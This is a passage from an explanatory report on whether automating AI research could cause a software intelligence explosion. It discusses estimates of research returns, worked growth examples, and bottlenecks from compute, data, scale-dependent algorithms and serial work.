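- The *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/*n* to A. The times add up to about 100 times the length of the first generation, so A reaches infinity at that point. When only one such length remains, however, A has risen by just 460 or so.

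A model with a singularity can therefore be much less dramatic, over any range that matters, than a model without one.

Generation times can fall even if developers train every new model from scratch. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of training a better one. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates very roughly that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of software research doubles. A sixth doubling could be used to halve the training time. Retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it, as long as companies could keep shortening training runs.

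Ord doubts that they could do so indefinitely. He expects every kind of improvement to need some minimum time, whether for training, experiments or manufacturing. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software that connects it to its tools, but he thinks these would soon stop producing gains unless the model itself improved. He concludes that a very strong feedback loop would normally produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. However, he is not predicting a loop that strong, and he said in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that recursive self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion.

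### A worked example

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency doubles with each generation of AI. The first generation takes 26 weeks, and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before. The second takes 20.8 weeks, the third 16.6, and so on. The total is a geometric series:

26 + 20.8 + 16.64 + … = 26 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 130 weeks

Infinitely many doublings fit into two and a half years. But if every generation must take at least one week, that minimum applies from the sixteenth generation onward, because the fifteenth takes 1.14 weeks and the sixteenth would have taken 0.91.

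| Generations completed | Efficiency, starting at 1 | Week, with no floor | Week, with a one-week floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 26 | 26 |
| 5 | 32 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 116.0 | 116.0 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 125.4 | 125.4 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 128.5 | 130.4 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 129.8 | 140.4 |
| 44 | about 18 trillion | 129.99 | 154.4 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 130 | never |

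With the floor, there is no singularity. In week 130, when efficiency would otherwise have become infinite, it is about 524,000 times its starting value. From then on it grows exponentially, doubling every week, which is 26 times the original pace.

The floor makes much less difference in practice. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill roughly estimated that software could improve by 13 orders of magnitude, which is slightly more than 43 doublings. Without a floor, the forty-fourth generation arrives in week 130, and with a one-week floor it arrives about 24 weeks later. A four-week floor matters more, because it applies from the tenth generation and delays the forty-fourth until week 253, almost five years after the start.

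The total is also sensitive to how fast the generations shorten. If each takes 80 percent as long as the last, their length halves about every three generations. If halving took six generations, as in Forethought's estimate with retraining, each would take 89 percent as long as the last, and the total would be 238 weeks instead of 130.

Ord expects a real explosion, if one happens, to go through similar phases. Growth is exponential at first, at a pace that human researchers set. It speeds up as AI takes over the work and shortens the generations. Once the generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as AI nears a ceiling. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, since rising growth rates alone don't show how far the process can go.

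### Efficiency and intelligence

Most of these models describe what Ord calls a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson distinguish efficiency improvements from capability improvements, which let AI do new tasks or do old ones better. The two overlap because a company that can train models more efficiently can train a more capable one on the same chips.

The equation L = C × A fits the cost of running AI best, but existing estimates of r mostly concern training efficiency. Chan and colleagues note that using these estimates requires the further, questionable assumption that a more capable model is worth proportionately more researchers. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, this assumption understates the value of capability.

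Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates the problem using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. His own model divides research into many tasks, some done by AI and the rest by people. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computation does on those tasks.

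Efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion in this model, because the tasks that only people can do hold up the others. The most that unlimited AI labour could multiply research output is:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for too little on others. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks. If σ is zero, so that no substitution is possible, the limit is tenfold, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370-fold. With the same σ, raising AI's share to 99 percent increases the limit to about 130,000-fold.

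Capability alone isn't enough either. If AI can do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company has to spread the same computation over more work. Tadepalli therefore derives two conditions, and self-sustaining acceleration requires both:

- efficiency: λη/β > 1
- capability: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

When the technology level A rises by 1 percent, research work per unit of computation rises by η percent, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. If A measures efficiency directly, η is 1 and the efficiency condition is the familiar r > 1. The capability condition, which is new, requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of research, though AI never has to take over all of them.

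An infinite score on a measure of capability might not mean unlimited intelligence. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system is 100 percent reliable. That may be impressive, but it is not paradoxical. He thinks the same is true of METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an AI has a 50 percent chance of completing. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

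## Estimates of the returns to AI research

If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would accelerate if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1 and slow down if r were below 1. No fully automated laboratory exists, so researchers estimate r from the history of human research by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew.

### Chips, farming and medicine

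Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for a range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* In every case, research effort had risen substantially while the results per researcher had fallen sharply. Doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chan and colleagues cite the same pattern in farming and drug development, where steady progress required far more research labour than before.

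These findings are compatible with r above 1. Chip density doubled about every two years, or some 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is only about four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar figures for the cost of computing power, about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though they suspect that both are somewhat too high. In the economy as a whole, research effort has grown faster than income per person, which puts r below 1. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but each doubling of research effort achieved far more in chips.

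The figure for chips is high partly because Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. An r for labour alone, with equipment held fixed, would be lower.

### Two growth rates, both uncertain

Cunningham and colleagues show that when algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6.

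To measure growth in efficiency, analysts usually pick a level of performance on some test and record how much less computation later models need to reach it. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so each trend depends on a handful of models and can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from these two models, at a fivefold gain every month, would give a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

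A 2026 newsletter post from Epoch AI sets such outliers aside. The estimates it collects for whole models have central values between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, with very wide margins of error. The author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Using a 10-fold annual gain instead of a 3-fold one multiplies r by 2.1.

Research effort is no easier to measure. Some analysts count the people who publish in a field, and others use the staff numbers and computing budgets of AI companies.

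### What the estimates say

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson began their analysis with an Epoch AI study of computer vision, the branch of AI that recognizes images. Training efficiency in that field doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. When effort was measured by the number of researchers, the median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 percent interval of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for related fields were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning and scheduling), 1.6 for AI that learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems such as 3-SAT.

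Eth and Davidson then allowed for improvements that these data miss and arrived at a best guess of between 1 and 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because a software-only explosion would have only a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are judgements, and they change the estimate about as much as the choice of field does.

Ho and Whitfill used publication records to measure research effort in three subfields: computer vision, trial-and-error learning and language models. Their central estimates of the returns lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models have the highest estimate and the only 90 percent interval entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71.

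They got a lower figure from the inputs of a single company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computation counts for two-thirds of research effort and efficiency tripled each year, r is 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar calculation for the leading companies. They assume that efficiency, staff and the computation used for experiments all triple each year, so r is exactly 1.

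Even that estimate may be too high for 2026. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the computation that companies spend on running AI coding agents, for lack of data. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to such agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this computation would raise the growth of effort and lower r, unless efficiency has also grown faster. Both company-based figures treat chips as part of the effort, so they apply when people and chips increase together. Extra AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would probably achieve less.

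In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden start from the same computer-vision estimate and set out their adjustments one by one.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Doubled | More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Raised by 45 percent | The data leave out improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
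| Cut by a quarter | The computation available for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Multiplied by 9/16 | Researchers could no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Reduced by 0.5 | Returns will probably worsen by 2030 | 1.2 |

These steps are rough, as the factor of 9/16 illustrates. An OpenAI study that held performance fixed found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months rather than every nine, and Davidson and Houlden assumed that growing hardware explained the difference.

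They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, from a third of the median to three times the median, and the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60 percent. That probability follows directly from the range. They gave equal weight to equal ratios, so r is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. This gives a 58 percent chance that r is above 1, the level above which progress accelerates. A slightly different range would have given a different probability, so the 60 percent adds no evidence beyond the range itself.

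Davidson and Houlden also estimate how much faster software would improve as soon as AI took over, before any feedback. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. Answers from five researchers they surveyed imply that software progress would speed up 10-fold or 28-fold, depending on how the question was asked. A simple economic model gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Combining this with their range for r and a ceiling on software improvement, they estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would.

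Several of these estimates suggest that r is probably a little above 1, but they are far from independent. Both Forethought papers start from the same computer-vision study, and Ho and Whitfill use that study's method of counting publications. The company-based estimates use different data and are lower.

### From r to a timetable

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate the 17-month path to a tenfold pace of progress mentioned in the previous section. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so a tenfold pace requires log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time better software currently takes to double training efficiency, and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before.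 The total is 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. At that point, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If r is 0.8 instead and λ stays at 1.40, the same steps give a β of 1.75, so each doubling takes 27 percent longer than the last. The table shows the month in which efficiency reaches each level.

| Doublings | Efficiency, starting at 1 | Month, if r = 1.39 | Month, if r = 1 | Month, if r = 0.8 |
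|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 14.1 | 22.5 | 38.7 |
| 7 | 128 | 16.1 | 31.5 | 73.2 |
| 9 | 512 | 17.3 | 40.5 | 129.1 |

After nine doublings, progress is 11 times as fast as at the start in the first case and a ninth as fast in the last, which takes almost eleven years to reach that point. Two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals contain both 0.8 and 1.39, so their data for those subfields are consistent with both cases.

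The 17-month estimate also depends on an unusual value of λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which would mean that larger teams waste less effort than small ones. Most economists expect the opposite, and Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. With λ at 0.6 and r still at 1.39, each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the last, and progress takes about 37 months to become ten times as fast. Progress still accelerates, but people have more than twice as long to react.

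In another respect the calculation is conservative, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate speed-up from having a large AI workforce. With such a speed-up, progress could be very fast for a while even if it was slowing down. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first year.

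### Which way the errors point

The most serious known bias makes r look too high. Computation grew rapidly over the years these estimates cover, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from larger training runs, especially where a new method works well only at large scale. In a software-only explosion, computation would stop growing, and Chan and colleagues conclude that r would then be lower than estimates from historical data.

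Better training data can have the same effect. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the training computation. Analysts usually count only the small model's computation, which exaggerates the gain in efficiency and therefore r.

Two omissions make r look too low. Most estimates cover only a model's main training run and leave out post-training, when developers teach the model to reason at length, use tools or follow instructions. Epoch AI's post cites estimates that a single post-training method usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would. The estimates also undervalue capability if, as the previous section suggested, no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one. Davidson and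 Houlden's first adjustment is meant to correct for this. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that doubling a model's effective training compute is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5.

Counting authors could make the estimate of r too high or too low. A narrow count of people who publish on language models leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas were used in language models, while a broad count includes many people whose work contributed nothing. Leaving people out biases r only if their number grew at a different rate from the number counted. For example, if efficiency triples each year and the number of authors counted doubles, r is 1.6, but if the full research community grows by only 50% a year, r is 2.7. Ho and Whitfill suspect an error of this kind in their figure for OpenAI, because the company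 also draws on academic research, which has probably grown more slowly.

Using training efficiency adds further doubt because the size of the AI workforce depends on the cost of running a model. By some measures, that cost has been falling even faster than the cost of training, and nobody knows whether estimates based on it would give a similar r.

No one knows how large these errors are, so they can't be added up. For a software-only explosion, the bias from rising computation deserves the most weight, because computation is the one input that would no longer grow. Epoch AI's post considers both this bias and the evidence that efficiency has grown faster than earlier studies assumed. Its author ended up thinking such an explosion less likely than he had before, though still possible.

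### When AI can reach only the easy gains

All these estimates describe AI that can do everything a human researcher can. Today's agents already improve AI software on their own, but mostly in shallow ways. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. Jones's equation describes the state of a technology with a single number, so it can't distinguish easy improvements from deep ones. Their model keeps track of both:

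share of apples left = h × e^(−ax − by) + (1 − h) × e^(−ax)

Here h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x is spending on people and y is spending on AI. The constants a and b are the rates at which people and AI find apples.

Suppose the robot can reach 40 percent of the apples and finds those ten times as fast as people do for the same money (a = 0.1 and b = 1). After one unit of spending, AI alone has picked 25 percent of all the apples and people alone 10 percent. After five units, each has picked about 40 percent. After ten, people have picked 63 percent and AI still only 40. Running the agent twice doesn't achieve twice as much, because the first run has already picked many of the apples it can reach.

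In this example, the plan that uses the fewest units is to put 1.8 into AI, which clears a third of the tree, and then go back to people. People still pick about 10 percent of the remaining apples with each unit, so AI has moved progress forward once without changing its rate. Each new model with a longer reach would bring another jump.

Cunningham and Shetty find signs of this pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Over 77 records, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 percent, and developers have since used it in models with up to a trillion weights. Two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, through changes such as replacing slow loops with faster library calls.

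METR (2026) used the same contest to find the budget at which people become better value than AI agents. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that each further 1 percent gain costs about $2,500 of human labour. It then ran six agents at high expense, starting from a record set in March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the break-even budget was at most about $3,000, which would buy a gain of little more than 1 percent from people. The cost of human labour is very uncertain, and the test didn't cover people working with agents. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so the figures may be out of date.

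The model still allows for an explosion. If the apples are improvements to AI itself, each harvest makes the robot taller. Progress sustains itself if there are enough apples just above the robot's reach for each gain in height to lead to a larger one. Once the robot can reach everything people can, the distinction between easy and deep improvements no longer limits it, and r again determines whether progress accelerates. Until then, an r measured on people overstates what agents can achieve alone, because people find both kinds of improvement.

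Better models should be able to solve harder problems. In an April 2026 paper, Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped solve about fifty problems on a well-known list, mostly the easiest, and that about six hundred remained. Tao thought the next big advance in the models might help solve a few more. Progress may be slower in designing the main training run of a large model, because testing a new training method at full scale is slow and expensive, whereas a computer can check a proof with little computation.

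## Compute, data and time as bottlenecks

An AI company with unlimited researchers would still have a limited number of chips on which to test their ideas. Researchers can rarely predict from theory which changes to a model will help, so they have to try them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computation in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have less than a thousandth as much computation for experiments, because the AI researchers would also need chips to run on.

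How much this would slow them depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments.

### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists often describe such trade-offs with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K is the computation available for experiments, L is research labour, and α is the weight of computation. Y, K and L all start at 1. The exponent ρ describes how well one input replaces the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is below 0, σ is below 1 and the scarcer input limits the pace.

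Suppose ρ is −0.2, the two inputs have equal weights, and K stays at 1. As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, which leaves Y = 0.5^(−5) = 32. Even an infinite number of researchers would therefore make research only about 30 times as fast. The table gives the pace for other values of ρ.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
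| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) discusses this argument and reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between 2-fold and 100-fold. A study of American manufacturing estimated σ at 0.7, which implies a cap of about 6-fold.

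Davidson gives several reasons to distrust these figures for AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because firms eventually find production methods suited to the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work this way within days or weeks.

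He also says that abundant researchers with a fixed stock of chips could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and make every piece of code more efficient. A washing-machine factory has few such options. He therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. This is an informed guess based on his own reasoning and conversations with researchers.

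Davidson judges that the exact value of ρ within this range would matter little until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests it would matter sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, research is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticizes the formula itself. It treats labour and computation alike, so it also implies that more computation would eventually be useless without more people. Greenblatt estimates that the computation available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the number of people by only three or four. With ρ at −0.2 and equal weights at the start, the formula implies that computation should now take up about a tenth of research budgets, but companies spend heavily on it and still want more. The formula's results also depend on the starting point.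 Applied to a company with a single slow researcher, it would have implied that no workforce, however large, could ever be more than 32 times as productive.

Davidson accepts that this counts against the simple version of the formula. He thinks it is a weaker objection if the scarce input is the number of large experiments, each nearly the size of a company's biggest training run, because that number has not grown.

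### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research directly, using data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with computation should respond by buying far more computation per researcher, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio.

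In their baseline model, each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computation went with 2.58 percent more computation per employee. That puts σ at 2.58, so labour and computation substitute for each other easily.

The alternative model counts experiments as the number of largest-size training runs a company could afford. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept buying computation, which suggests that people could not replace it. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

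Whitfill and Wu show how much depends on σ if AI does the research and the number of chips stays fixed:

- If σ is above 1, the usual condition for acceleration applies: r must be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r must be multiplied by labour's share of research effort. With a share of one half, an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7 and progress fades.
- If σ is below 1, lasting acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. A human team of constant size could then produce an explosion too, which they consider fairly implausible.

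Their two models give different results because they differ on whether useful experiments must grow in size along with the largest training runs. If they must, better algorithms don't relieve the compute shortage, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full-scale training in the same proportion. Testing ideas at a thousandth of full size would allow a thousand times as many experiments, but that gain would come only once. For progress to keep accelerating, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting full-scale results from small tests.

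The data are insufficient to choose between the models. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had a single figure for how OpenAI divided its computation between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which is a serious flaw in a model meant to measure the effect of such experiments. The baseline result is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of computation. When they used a different method, σ fell to 0.89, below the threshold.

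Davidson offers a historical argument against the pessimistic model. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past decade. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. But the argument holds only if the measured progress came from new ideas rather than from the growth of the training runs.

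### Algorithms that work better at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt that assumption. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the changes had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

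They then trained models of different sizes to compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach one level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one.

Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The move to an early form of the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data accounts for another factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributes a factor of 2.6. The first two changes matter more at large scale, and together they provide 88 percent of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

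A single invention can look like years of steady progress if companies keep training larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a trend in which recent models become 63 percent more efficient every year compared with an LSTM of the same size, but don't improve compared with an ordinary transformer.

If training runs stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop as well. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

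C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. With T at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises C from 20 to 100. Raising A further, even to a million, doesn't increase C until the company has more computation. With A at a million, doubling T to 20 would raise C to 400.

Dependence on scale also makes good ideas harder to recognize. A method that greatly improves large models may show little benefit in a small test. The reverse also happens. Epoch AI's newsletter post quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". This weakens Davidson's case for small experiments, though AI researchers might find better ways to extrapolate from them. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small scales already works.

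The estimate for 2023 is very uncertain. The largest model in the scaling tests had 29 million weights, and according to Epoch AI's February 2026 post, the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of computation. The study also ends before companies began training models to reason at length. According to the same post, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Better data might explain that improvement, since scale cannot.

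### Data

Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress past 2028. Companies also pay experts to write examples for models to imitate, but people may struggle to write useful examples for models that outperform them.

Models can produce some of the missing data themselves by making many attempts at mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The amount of this data then depends on the available computation and the number of problems, which AI systems could help write.

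The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Companies now filter their training text heavily, add text written by other models, and spend billions of dollars on data. Gundlach and colleagues are more cautious, citing a comparison in which most older web-text datasets differed in training efficiency by at most a factor of three, although the makers of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain.

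If Millidge is right, AI could keep improving models of a fixed size by making better training data for them, so compute may be less of a bottleneck than the transformer's history suggests. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between filtering web text, which seems to give a one-time boost, and adding practice tasks, whose supply companies might keep expanding and whose design they might automate.

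This method suits AI research well because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. In biology, feedback may come from experiments that are slow, expensive and noisy. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve AI from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the feedback loop to continue. If data is scarce, AI research might keep accelerating while progress in medicine or management lags far behind.

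### Work that must happen in order

Large training runs take months, which could also slow progress. More efficient methods shorten these runs, and Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could also improve an existing model through further training and better tools instead of waiting for a new one. They found no direct evidence on how far either approach could go.

Adding more chips shortens a training run only up to a point. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so chips can share the work within a step but can't start the next one early. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) cites the general rule, Amdahl's law, which is also the limit in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If 30 days of a 90-day run were unavoidably sequential, adding chips could make the run at most three times as fast, though faster chips could shorten it further.

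Research as a whole has the same structure, since many experiments make sense only after the results of earlier ones. *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, which the economist Phil Trammell summarizes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), builds this limit into the growth equations. The usual equations allow for duplicated effort, but they imply that enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of improvements.

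He adds a quantity called parallelization technology, which covers everything that helps people or machines divide work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. At any moment, either the number of researchers or this technology limits effective research, whichever is scarcer. Three outcomes are possible once AI does the research:

- If parallelization technology keeps up with the growing workforce, the usual conclusions hold.
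- If it lags somewhat behind, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If it lags further, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

Suppose r would be 1.4 if any number of researchers could work at once. If each 1 percent increase in the workforce raises the number who can usefully work together by only 0.8 percent, the effective r is 1.4 × 0.8, or 1.12, and progress still accelerates. At about 0.71 percent, the effective r is 1 and growth is exponential. At 0.6 percent, the effective r is 0.84 and progress slows.

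Machines should be easier to coordinate than people, because copies start with the same knowledge. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, but not to remove the limit on that number. Copies also tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did together. Developers could train AI researchers to think differently from one another. Each could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding researchers.

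Trammell's argument is more convincing as a correction to the equations than as a forecast. It shows that an r above 1 is not enough to prove an explosion would occur, but nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves.

### Which limits would stop an acceleration

Some of these bottlenecks would end an acceleration, while others would only limit how fast progress could be or how widely it could spread. The table assumes that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. New chips would raise the compute limits, but building them takes time.

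| Bottleneck | Effect if it is severe | An experiment that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for experiments | Stops acceleration: research reaches a maximum effort, then slows as ideas get harder to find | Give research teams random amounts of labour and computation |
| Algorithms that need scale | Stops acceleration: capability levels off until training runs grow | Repeat the comparison of old and new designs with much larger models |
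| Data | Limits acceleration to fields where computers can check the answers | Train a model only on checkable tasks and test it on other kinds |
| Length of training runs | Caps how often new models appear, though each could still be much better | Keep improving one model without retraining it, and record when the gains run out |
| Work that must happen in order | Slows acceleration or stops it, depending on how fast coordination improves | Give growing numbers of AI agents the same problem and the same deadline |

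A bottleneck can also affect only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes whose costs sum to the total. If each accounts for half the cost and AI makes one of them almost free, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Growth speeds up temporarily, which could look like the start of an explosion.

Analysts who have studied these limits give an explosion a modest chance. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will rise by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's post puts the chance of a similar rise at about 15 percent. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and a fellow economist who cowrote the paper containing his formula said that the evidence for any one bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

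Only the AI companies could run most of these experiments at full scale. Randomly assigning people and chips to research teams would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, and both. If doubling either input alone achieved little but doubling both achieved a lot, that would suggest a low σ. Trammell's proposed test could use the NanoGPT contest, with more agents in each round. It would show when extra agents start repeating each other's work, and how much improved coordination software delays that point.

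## Growth through chips, factories and energy

The number of chips is fixed only in the short run. AI can help design better chips, robots can help build more of them, and AI companies can spend their earnings on both. These feedback loops are slower than the software loop because they depend on factories and power stations. But the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours says in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that the evidence for the chip loop is stronger, since decades of investment have already produced far better chips.

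Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by the loops each one needs. The delays in the table are rough.

| Kind of explosion | What AI has to improve | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and tools | Training a new model: weeks or months |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology, including the machines that make chips | Getting a new design into production: months to a few years |
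| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and the number of chips | Building factories and power stations: years |

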